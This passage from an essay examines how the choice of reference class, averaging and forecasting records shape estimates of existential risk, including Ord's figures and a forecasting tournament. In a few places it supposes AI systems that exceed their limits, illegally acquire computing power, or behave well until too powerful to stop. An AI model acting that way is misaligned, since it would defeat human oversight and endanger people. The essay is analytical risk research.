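The last choice is what counts as the outcome. The yearly rates in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* imply an 87% chance per century of at least one event that kills 1% or more of humanity, but only an 18% chance of one that kills 10% or more. The term "existential risk" doesn't settle which outcome is meant, because its scope varies. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the subject, notes that the term includes an irrecoverable collapse short of extinction, but uses it only for scenarios related to extinction. Another author may use it to include a permanent dictatorship. Estimators can settle this choice by stating which outcome they mean, whereas stating a starting date or a list of the class's members does not make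 it the right one.

The estimates also depend on the prior and the type of curve, as the sections on survival and war showed, but those are choices about how to use a reference class after picking one.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, calls this the classic response to the problem and notes that almost all later theories keep some form of it. Hájek objected in 2007 that "reliable" is vague and that classes overlap and can't all be ranked by narrowness.

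The vagueness matters a great deal when the record contains no events. Suppose we call a record reliable if a yearly risk of one in a thousand would give it a 90% chance of containing at least one catastrophe. It must then cover about 2,300 years, so we couldn't use the nuclear age as a reference class until about 4245. Until then, Reichenbach's rule would have us use a longer record made up mostly of years without nuclear weapons. A laxer standard would let us use the 81 years since 1945, but they are compatible with a wide range of yearly risks.

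Overlapping classes are a problem even when data are plentiful. In a puzzle that Roth and Tolbert discuss, 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout. His chance of having paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a Scout or a Canadian, and neither Scouts nor Canadians are a subset of the other group.

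The counts in this version settle the matter. Ten people paid, including nine Scouts and two Canadians, so one of them must be both, and that can only be Alfred. The percentages alone would not have shown this. For AI, we have no count of cases that are both threatening inventions and more capable newcomers, so we can't choose between those classes in the same way.

Hájek points out that narrowness can rank two classes only when one contains the other. Hominins are a narrower class than mammals, but neither is narrower or wider than interstate wars.

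Followed literally, the rule also leads to absurd classes. The narrowest class for any individual contains only that individual. For humanity, it might be the technological civilisations of Earth, a class whose only member so far still exists. Thorn adds the problem of gerrymandered classes. In his example, we want to know the chance that a neighbour's dachshund, Flint, will live to twelve. The class of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before twelve is very narrow, and almost none of its members reach twelve. A similar class for humans would contain *Homo sapiens*, the dodo and the mammoth. Most theories exclude such classes by relying on intuition about which properties support generalisation. Thorn tries to replace that intuition with explicit tests of relevance.

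The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed a rule for cases where the narrower class contains too little information, in which each class has an interval of possible frequencies. The narrower class is used instead of the wider one unless the wider class's interval fits inside the narrower class's interval. For example, if we know that 25% of Californians have degrees, but only that the share among southern Californians is between 10% and 40%, we use 25% as the estimate for a southern Californian.

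Humanity's 200,000-year survival record gives a yearly extinction risk between zero and about 1 in 87,000. The years since 1945, a narrower class, give a range from zero to 1 in 35. The first interval lies inside the second, so Kyburg's rule selects the longer record. That choice is sensible for asteroids but badly wrong for nuclear weapons, and the rule gives the same result for both because it compares only the intervals. Thorn, using a different example, also concludes that Kyburg's condition allows too many wide classes.

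### Classes with the same causes

Most people would answer that nuclear war needs its own class because its causes didn't exist before 1945. The philosopher Wesley Salmon made this idea statistically precise. He called a class homogeneous if no further division would change the frequency of the outcome, and he recommended using the broadest homogeneous class. Drivers in general are not homogeneous, because dividing them into drunk and sober changes the crash rate, though dividing them by eye colour presumably doesn't.

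Roth and Tolbert point out that no finite amount of data can establish that a class is homogeneous, because the definition covers every possible way of dividing it. A record with no events has the opposite problem of passing the test too easily. Humanity has never gone extinct, so the frequency of extinction is zero however its history is divided, whether at 1945 or between wartime and peacetime. All 200,000 years therefore look like one homogeneous class, even if the underlying risk has changed.

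Causal knowledge can guide the choice of reference class better than frequencies alone. Physics and astronomy give good reasons to think that asteroids hit the Earth about as often now as 10,000 years ago, so the long record is a fair guide to them. Causal knowledge also rules out using the long record for nuclear war. Causal similarity seems the most useful of all the rules when the record contains no catastrophes, because we can use it to reject a class without waiting for a catastrophe.

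But once an estimator has removed every year and every species that lacks the new cause, no cases remain in the class for an unbuilt technology. To get any number, they must readmit cases that differ in some important way and decide which differences to tolerate. Hájek's worry about circularity also applies here, because judging which causes matter requires some idea of what makes extinction more probable.

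### Letting the data choose

Lawyers face the same problem in court, where each side picks the class that suits it. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and needs to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants to compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant would rather compare her with smokers or with women who take hormone supplements, since she does both. Jurors can use intuition to reject a silly class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but the parties will propose only plausible ones.

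Cheng's solution comes from model selection, the branch of statistics for deciding how complicated a model should be. His example is a graph of students' grades against their hours of study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A wiggly curve passes closer to the points but partly follows chance variation, so it predicts new students' grades badly. He argues that a reference class that is too narrow also follows chance variation, while one that is too broad misses real patterns, as the straight line can.

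Statisticians have formulas that reward fit and penalise complexity. One of the best known is Akaike's information criterion,

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data and $L$ is the highest probability it can give to what happened. The model with the lowest score wins. Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the single best model for anything, and claims only to have solved the problem for courts, which just need to know which of two proposed classes is better. That limit would be tolerable here, since arguments about catastrophe often come down to two rival classes as well.

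When the record contains no events, the criterion always prefers the widest reference class, because only the penalty for complexity separates the models. One model might give humanity a single yearly extinction risk for all 200,000 years, and another might allow a different risk after 1945. Both fit the record perfectly by setting every risk to zero, so $L$ is 1 for both and its logarithm is 0. The first model scores 2 and the second scores 4, so the criterion prefers the single long record. If the true risk had jumped to 1% a year in 1945, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving to produce the same record, and the criterion would then have made the same choice.

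The formula does work on borrowed records that contain events. It could help decide whether large-bodied mammals need a separate extinction rate from small ones. But it can compare two models only when both describe the same data, so it can't choose between mammal lifespans and war deaths.

*Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* adds that such criteria can't correct for overfitting when researchers design a model after seeing the data, or test many models without a positive reason for each. Anyone choosing a reference class for human extinction already knows that it has never happened, and can invent almost any number of new classes.

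*Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010), a mathematician's reply to a law professor's proposal, suggests a simpler method that data analysts use on large databases. Under this method, a feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, and the right class consists of all the cases that share every relevant feature with the new one. In the trial of Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian drug smuggler, the court had to estimate how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips. It used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. Nobody thought toll collectors were the right comparison, though Shonubi also worked as one at a bridge.

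Nothing can correlate with an outcome that never varies, so this method finds no relevant features in a zero-event record. Franklin allows people to use prior knowledge of relevance instead, which he says is often sound. But he warns that it has persistent biases, including a tendency to give too much weight to very rare disasters, and wants expert committees or cross-examination to check it. For human extinction, people would have to choose the relevant features from this prior knowledge alone.

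### Many predictions at once

Machine-learning systems make thousands of predictions, and Roth and Tolbert show that this makes disagreements between classes easier to resolve. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will return within twelve weeks. Both look accurate on every group anyone has checked, yet they often disagree about individuals. Their procedure takes the patients on whom the models differ substantially and splits them into two groups by which model gives the higher risk. It compares both models' predictions for the larger group with what happened to those patients. Since the models' average predictions for that group are far apart, at least one must be wrong, and the procedure corrects it.

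Each correction reduces the model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. The models then agree about nearly everyone. In an example with fairly accurate starting models, Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 recorded outcomes are enough to give 95% confidence that the final models agree to within five percentage points on 95% of patients.

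One model of human extinction risk might base its estimate for every century on the long historical record, while another gives the same estimates for the past but a much higher risk after 1945. The two differ only about the period since 1945, which is less than a century long and offers almost no outcomes to test them against.

A margin of five percentage points is also far too wide for rare events, since 0.01% and 4% would count as agreement. Under the same formula and other settings, narrowing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would raise the number of outcomes to about 30 billion. Roth and Tolbert themselves hold that data can't remove the problem for a single individual.

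In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) goes further and argues that "the reference class problem is not actually a problem". On this account, there is no true probability to discover, and every probability is the output of a prediction method that reduces a situation to a few features, such as a woman's age and genes, and then turns them into a number. Höltgen adds that even Hájek's conditional probabilities don't determine a single number, because two doctors can put a patient in the same class but consult different mortality tables.

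What makes a method good is calibration, which means that over a given set of events, its predictions add up to the number of events that occur. If $p_i$ is the prediction for event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, calibration requires

$$\sum_i p_i=\sum_i y_i.$$

Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes you one unit of annoyance and getting wet causes three. Carrying it then minimizes your expected annoyance whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated above and below that threshold, you can work out in advance how much annoyance this policy will cause. Different reference classes may give calibrated predictions for different sets of days or people, so Höltgen advises choosing a method you expect to be calibrated on the set you care about.

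This is a good answer for an insurer with thousands of customers like John Smith, but it works badly for human extinction. A forecast of zero for each of the past 2,000 centuries would have been perfectly calibrated, while a forecast of 0.05% for each would have predicted one extinction in total, when none occurred. But the zero forecast's calibration is no reason to think the next century is safe.

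Höltgen concedes much of this, accepting that we can't simply assume predictions will be calibrated on a small set of particularly grave decisions, such as a choice of treatment for breast cancer. A method's past calibration on other events still gives some reason to trust it, though perhaps not much. A forecaster's success at predicting rain and elections is weak evidence about their forecasts of extinction.

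### Averaging the classes

An estimator who can't choose a class might average several. Franklin describes the problem of combining conflicting classes as unsolved, and illustrates it with Jones, a Texan philosopher in an imaginary world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds both give Jones a 50% chance of being a millionaire. But the data include no Texan philosophers, so nearly all of them or almost none might be millionaires.

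The arithmetic and geometric means of catastrophe estimates usually disagree. Suppose four reference classes give extinction risks of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 2.8%, and the 10% class accounts for nine-tenths of it. The geometric mean is 0.32%, roughly halfway between the extremes on a logarithmic scale.

As with Freitas-Groff's averages, taking the arithmetic mean amounts to assuming that one of the four classes is the right guide and that each has a 25% chance of being it. Taking the geometric mean treats all four as noisy measurements of the same risk. That would suit four laboratories measuring one quantity with poor instruments better than it suits classes as different as mammals, wars and inventions.

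Someone who wants a particular answer can get it from either mean by adding or dropping a class.

| Classes averaged | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 2.8% | 0.32% |
| Without the 10% class | 0.37% | 0.10% |
| With a fifth class at 50% | 12% | 1.0% |
| With a fifth class at one in a billion | 2.2% | 0.016% |

An alarmist will prefer the arithmetic mean, because one high estimate is enough to keep it high. The arithmetic mean of five classes can't fall below a fifth of the highest estimate, so a sceptic who has to accept that mean needs to drop the class with the highest estimate or add a great many low ones. The geometric mean has no such lower limit, and one tiny estimate cuts it by a factor of twenty.

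This can happen without bad faith. A researcher who enters mammals twice, once with rates from fossils and once with rates from DNA, doubles their influence. Freitas-Groff reduced the weights of overlapping measures for this reason, but had to judge how much they overlapped. Researchers who weight classes equally still face the reference class problem, because they must decide how to count classes rather than past events.

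We cannot get the weights from experience either, because surviving the 81 years since 1945 would be almost as likely with a risk of 10% per century as with one of 0.01%.

The difference between the means can also hide a mistake about what the numbers represent. *Dissolving AI Risk* puts the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, the geometric mean of a large set of simulated forecasts. One objection is that the simulations represent possible worlds, with a 7.6% chance that we live in one where the risk exceeds 35%. On that reading, 1.6% can't be the overall probability, because those dangerous worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%. The geometric mean might still describe a typical forecast, but someone deciding whether to bet on a catastrophe would need the arithmetic mean.

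### Reporting a range

When no class is the narrowest, Reichenbach advised making no judgement until more data arrived. Thorn thinks this is too strict. He finds it reasonable to conclude that if 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, and Flint is both, then Flint's chance is between 40% and 60%.

A range drawn from several reference classes shows how far those classes disagree, but it doesn't set limits on the risk. Small boarhounds might be unusually healthy or unusually sickly, and their true rate could lie well outside the range, as with Venn's consumptive Englishmen in Madeira.

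Still, a range shows what the estimator knows more accurately than an average does. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability, a set of probabilities that represents one person's uncertainty. Höltgen suggests using imprecise predictions for vague beliefs or for disagreements between methods. When there is no trusted method, the estimator faces Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties.

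A range of probabilities makes it harder to decide whether to act when the range includes the threshold for acting. If the threshold for carrying an umbrella is a 25% chance of rain, a forecast of 30% to 60% is as useful as a single number, because you would carry the umbrella at any value in that range. With a forecast of 10% to 40%, you would carry it at some values and not at others, so the forecast doesn't settle the decision.

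Ranges for catastrophe risks are so wide that they will often include the threshold above which a precaution is worth its price. Suppose a precaution would eliminate a risk and is worth buying if the risk is above 1%. The four classes in the averaging example give a range of 0.01% to 10%, which doesn't settle whether to buy it. A precaution cheap enough to be worth buying at a risk of 0.001% would be worth buying at every value in the range. The range therefore still supports cheap measures, but is least helpful for the expensive ones that people argue about.

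Höltgen says it may be sensible to be more averse to risk when the stakes are high and the decisions few. But if a government always acted on the top of the range, its policy would depend on the most alarming class anyone had proposed. A new class that gave an estimate of 50% would change the policy even if hardly anyone believed it. Caring only about the worst outcome is more extreme still, since it would mean carrying an umbrella whenever the chance of rain was above zero.

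A more permissive policy allows any action that is best for at least one probability in the range. Under that policy, a government could build an expensive shelter one year because the risk might be 10%, then demolish it the next to save on upkeep because the risk might be 0.01%. It would have paid for the shelter and lost its protection without learning anything or changing its range. Using any single probability from the range in both years would have ruled out one of the two decisions, but the government would first have had to choose one. If, as some argue, evidence can't narrow the range, gathering more of it would not settle that choice.

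## Whether the sensitivity undermines headline figures

The philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees and Toby Ord produced the best-known headline figures, meaning single numbers for the total risk over some period. In 1996 Leslie called humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent", which implies a risk of at least 30%, or about 7% per century if the risk stays constant. In 2003 Rees gave our present civilisation "no better than fifty-fifty" odds of surviving to the end of this century. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six.

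Aird (2020) lists all three in a database of such estimates. The three describe different events, so we can't rank them by how pessimistic they are. Someone could accept both Rees's figure and Ord's, because a civilisation that collapses may later recover.

### What the figures rest on

Leslie used the doomsday argument to help form his prior. Beard and colleagues note that priors matter unusually much for estimates of extinction risk because there is so little evidence to correct them. One version of the argument has yielded a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity dies out within 5,100 years, and another a 20% chance that it dies out within the next century. Beard and colleagues classify Rees's figure as an individual opinion without clear reasoning behind it, offered as a scientist's warning.

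Ord gives the most detail. The table shows his estimates for the next hundred years, as Aird and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* report them.

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Judgement |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| Unforeseen human-made hazards | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| Other human-made hazards | 1 in 50 | Judgement |
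| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Judgement, with some help from the survival record |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 | Past eruptions and the survival record |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Past impacts, astronomy and the survival record |

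Only the estimates in the last two rows rest mainly on a reference class. Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000, which is within the range of extinction rates for mammals. He does not count pandemics as natural, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread. Even for eruptions and asteroids, humanity's long survival is stronger evidence against a high risk of extinction than against a high risk of permanent collapse.

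The natural risks barely affect the total, which would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points if they were ten times as high. The four largest rows alone combine to about 18% if the hazards are independent, slightly more than one in six, presumably because Ord rounded his figures. Most of the one in six therefore has no reference class supporting it, which is the only reason a different choice of class would not have changed it. Such estimates are normal in this field. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI.

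Ord warns that his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If every estimate were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the total would be about 6% or about 47%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes even this margin as surprisingly narrow. A comment on that essay suggests that the margin reflects how far Ord expects new information to move him, in which case it doesn't measure how far other informed people might differ from him.

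In a response to Ord, James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, about 200 times lower than Ord's estimate, and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, about 17,000 times lower. Fodor's AI figure covers only one route to catastrophe, and he says nobody should take his numbers very seriously.

### A tournament of forecasters

Forecasting tournaments aim to improve on individual judgement by asking many people and rewarding accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and short-range questions that can stand in for long-range ones are hard to find. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see what such a contest could achieve.

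The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts on the hazards or on existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. Because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, they used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

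The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, as reported by Rose Hadshar, who wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, and in the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
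| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |

The expert figures for AI come from about thirty AI specialists, and the middle half of their estimates for extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Months of discussion changed few minds in either group.

Hadshar's claim that Ord and the superforecasters agree on how the main risks compare, despite their different absolute numbers, is only roughly true. Ord thinks AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, but by the superforecasters' medians it is about five times as dangerous. The superforecasters also rank nuclear war above engineered pathogens, putting the risk of extinction at 0.074% and 0.01% respectively, while Ord considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

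### What the forecasters said about base rates

Participants did use reference classes when they could find them. Bridget Williams, also writing with the institute, reports that for disease, the teams usually began with how often a pathogen had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. Their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on which centuries and epidemics they included, and were most commonly 0.3% to 0.35%. The most common estimates imply a 20% to 24% chance by 2100, but the full range implies about 7% to 32%.

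Most forecasters then set their estimates below the base rate because of vaccines, antibiotics and better hygiene. Scott Alexander reports in *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts settled on 8% and the superforecasters on 4%. He observes that the two groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data but disagreed about events that had never happened.

There are few past biological attacks to count, and forecasters disagreed about whether to include attempted and suspected attacks as well as confirmed ones. Most counted only events that matched the question exactly, which gave a base rate of zero for most types of attack. The main exception was state attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, because Japan used biological weapons against China in the Second World War. Some forecasters also counted the siege of Caffa in 1346 and colonists' use of smallpox.

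For AI, the teams mostly argued about mechanisms. Some thought an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and others replied that it would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. The closest thing to a base rate was the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Alexander quotes, recalls sceptics pointing to technologies such as the internet that had affected the economy less than people predicted. This is the class of failed prophecies again, and it is weak because it is better evidence about the forecasters than about the hazard.

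### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on these figures. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: counting similar cases, deducing it from a reliable theory, or relying on a forecaster with a good record. They think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

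They accept that no event has a perfect reference class. For car accidents, changing the data might move the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for insurers. But they argue that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is a little too strong. Incidents in which existing AI systems exceed their limits are some evidence about control, although they are far from enough to establish a frequency of extinction.

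A natural reply is that low estimates need a reference class too. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that even the superforecasters' numbers are vast overestimates, and they call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay asks how they can be so confident about that if the risk is so uncertain. They answer that people who want governments to restrict others' freedom must justify it. That may be a good rule for a democracy, but it only settles who must defend a policy and doesn't make an estimate of 0.01% better supported than one of 10%.

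Critics also object that a number makes a vague fear look like a measurement. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which bewildered experts. A survey experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, quoted by titotal, strengthens this objection. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the institute showed people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Superforecasters handle small probabilities more often and may be less easily swayed by how a question is asked, but this experiment didn't test them.

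The best defence of numbers is that they make disagreements more precise. Two people can both call a risk "negligible" when one means 1% and the other means one in a million. Numbers can also usefully show where a disagreement lies, even if they are wrong. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Most of the gap remained when both groups assumed that such an AI would arrive, so they probably disagree mainly about what it would do.

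### Why a good record may not help

The third justification is a forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor test it with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F reports them accurately, but G never reports less than 1% and so exaggerates every smaller risk, which makes F the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts are needed for a 95% chance that F scores higher.

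Let $\epsilon$ be G's minimum of 0.01. The two differ only on the fraction $\epsilon$ of events whose true probability is below it. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F's average advantage on those events is of order $\epsilon$. Averaged over all events, it is of order $\epsilon^2$, or about one in ten thousand. Luck makes scores vary much more than that, with a variance of about 0.1 per forecast, so the average of $N$ forecasts has a random error of about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. For that error to be well below $\epsilon^2$, we need

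$$N\sim\frac{1}{\epsilon^4}=100{,}000{,}000.$$

The Brier score uses squared errors, which makes the advantage even smaller, of order $\epsilon^3$. Detecting it would then take about $1/\epsilon^6$ forecasts, or a trillion if $\epsilon = 0.01$. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a systematic overestimate of tiny risks.

This result depends heavily on F and G predicting different events. If they predicted the same ones, they would score equally on every event above 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under the logarithmic score, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%.

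Larger errors are even easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, though the forecasts implied only a 5% chance of that. This test can detect overestimates of rare events in general, but it needs hundreds of comparable events. Human extinction has no such set, so the reference class problem, rather than how scoring works, prevents forecasters from detecting overestimates of its probability.

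Narayanan and Kapoor also give two reasons to expect overestimates. First, people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to enter a tournament about it. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, which quotes the institute's report, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement gives a lot of attention to existential risk. Second, the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher probability. This reason applies less to the tournament, which scored long-range forecasts by comparing them with other people's.

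The forecasters' track records have not settled the matter either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Their overall accuracy was nearly identical, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change.

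The institute found no significant correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks, so the experts' better record on AI may not justify giving their 3% more weight. People with high reciprocal scores did give lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters by that measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had 0.24%. But the superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who often talk to each other. Their skill at this may have little to do with skill at predicting a global catastrophe.

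### Whether quiet years count as evidence

Records may not identify the best forecasters, and a 2026 essay on LessWrong, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that time won't bring their estimates together. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific approaches agree on it after accounting for the evidence. The chance of an asteroid strike is canonical because new observations push everyone's estimates towards the same value, whatever they believed before. The essay says new evidence about AI doesn't have this effect.

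Suppose humanity is doomed according to one model and safe according to another. By Bayes' rule, years without a catastrophe change the odds between the models only if such years are more likely under one than the other. If both models predict quiet years up to now, nobody's odds change. The essay claims that even a thousand quiet years would leave people's priors unchanged.

The essay's claim depends on the model of doom. If doom means a constant 1% risk each year, the probability of a thousand quiet years is only 0.004%, so observing them would almost refute that model. The claim holds if the danger begins only when someone builds a particular kind of AI, because the years before that would be quiet whether or not the model is right. Many fears about superhuman AI take this form. Fears of nuclear war mostly concern a danger that already exists, so the years without one since 1945 do count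 against very high yearly risks.

More eventful years may not help either, because people can interpret the same event in opposite ways. In the essay's example, an AI discovers many unknown security flaws in software. One person might raise their risk estimate because they think this shows AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it, while another might lower theirs because they expect the warning to prompt governments to act.

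The essay's proposed solution is for both sides to agree in advance on a precursor and on what it would mean. One of its examples is an AI that illegally acquires $100 million worth of computing power on its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that such incidents happen in 20% of years if the doomed model is right and in 2% if the safe one is. One person starts 90% sure of the doomed model and another 10% sure.

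| What they observe | First person's belief in doom | Second person's belief in doom |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 10% |
| Ten years with no incidents | 54% | 1.4% |
| Thirty years with no incidents | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| Ten years, three of them with incidents | 99.95% | 96% |

The essay's conclusion is much too strong for hazards with visible precursors. A natural pandemic, for example, must spread from person to person before it can kill billions. Data on such precursors make the choice of prior matter little, even before any catastrophe has happened.

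The argument is more convincing for AI. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was too powerful to stop, there might be no incidents to see. People who disagree about the risk may also struggle to find precursors on which their predictions differ. The Forecasting Research Institute found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-range indicators between the participants who were most and least worried about AI. When two people make the same prediction, its outcome can't show which of them is right about extinction. The question of whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists looks slightly more promising, since the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. But an early arrival would test their views on timing more than on danger.

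### Three different complaints

These criticisms can lead to three verdicts on a headline figure, which people often confuse. The most severe is that the figure is meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor don't go that far. They say they object to the evidence, not to the principle of assigning probabilities to unique events. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* treats probabilities as degrees of belief, but it points out that nobody could confirm a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential after any finite time, because a ruined civilisation might recover a thousand years later. Two people could therefore classify the same future differently.

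This makes Ord's one in six vaguer than the tournament's figures, which use a population below 5,000 as the threshold. His figure still has meaning, because human extinction is a clear case and people can state how they would classify the others. The largest component of his estimate, "unaligned AI", is similarly ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether it includes an AI that faithfully obeys a dictator. A clearer definition would remove this ambiguity.

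A figure can also be meaningful but poorly supported. Rees's fifty-fifty estimate, nearly all of Ord's total, and the superforecasters' 0.38% all fit this description. Agreement between such figures adds less support than it seems to because, as Aird notes, many estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. But weak support for a figure is not a reason to replace it with a smaller one.

The mildest verdict is that a figure is usable only as part of a range, which Ord more or less accepts about his own. But it is hard to decide whose estimates belong in the range. If each of Ord's estimates is right to within a factor of three, his total runs from 6% to 47%. The tournament's medians for extinction run from 1% to 6%, so the two ranges barely overlap, partly because Ord includes catastrophes short of extinction. Whether a combined range of 1% to 47% is useful depends on the decision.

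### When the spread changes a decision

Suppose a catastrophe with probability $p$ would kill $H$ people, and a policy would remove a fraction $r$ of that risk at a cost equivalent to $C$ lives. Counting only expected deaths, the policy is worth adopting if $prH$ is greater than $C$, which means

$$p>\frac{C}{rH}.$$

Take a research programme that costs $10 billion and would remove 1% of the risk of extinction from AI. Both figures are invented. If a government will spend $1 million to save a life, $C$ is 10,000. With eight billion lives at stake, the threshold is

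$$\frac{10{,}000}{0.01\times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.0125\%.$$

The superforecasters' 0.38% is thirty times the threshold, the AI experts' 3% is 240 times, and even the 0.088% from the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores is seven times. A government that trusts any of these groups should pay for the programme, so it doesn't have to decide which one is right.

Suppose a strict limit on AI development would halve the risk but delay new medicines, causing 40 million deaths. The threshold rises to 1%. The limit would save about 15 million lives in expectation on the superforecasters' figure, too few to justify it, and 120 million on the experts' figure, which would clearly justify it. The two figures differ by a factor of eight, which is small by the standards of this subject but enough to reverse the decision.

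The forecasters' own choices followed a similar pattern. Hadshar reports that the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks. The superforecasters and the experts both gave AI the largest share each time. When they had to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war in the survey after the tournament, while the experts still put AI first. Despite disagreeing on the size of the risk, the groups could agree on where a little more money should go, but not on how to divide the whole budget.

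Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The research programme would meet the first condition, but would meet the second only if it had other benefits. They reject the second policy because they expect limits on AI development to increase the risk. That makes $r$ negative in the formula, so no value of $p$ could justify the policy. People who disagree about $r$ can therefore agree on the headline figure and still want opposite policies.

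Very large values of $H$ create the opposite problem. If $H$ includes everyone who might ever be born, the threshold becomes so low that almost any estimate above zero justifies almost any policy with a positive $r$. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The spread of estimates then no longer affects the decision, but only because $H$ is so large.

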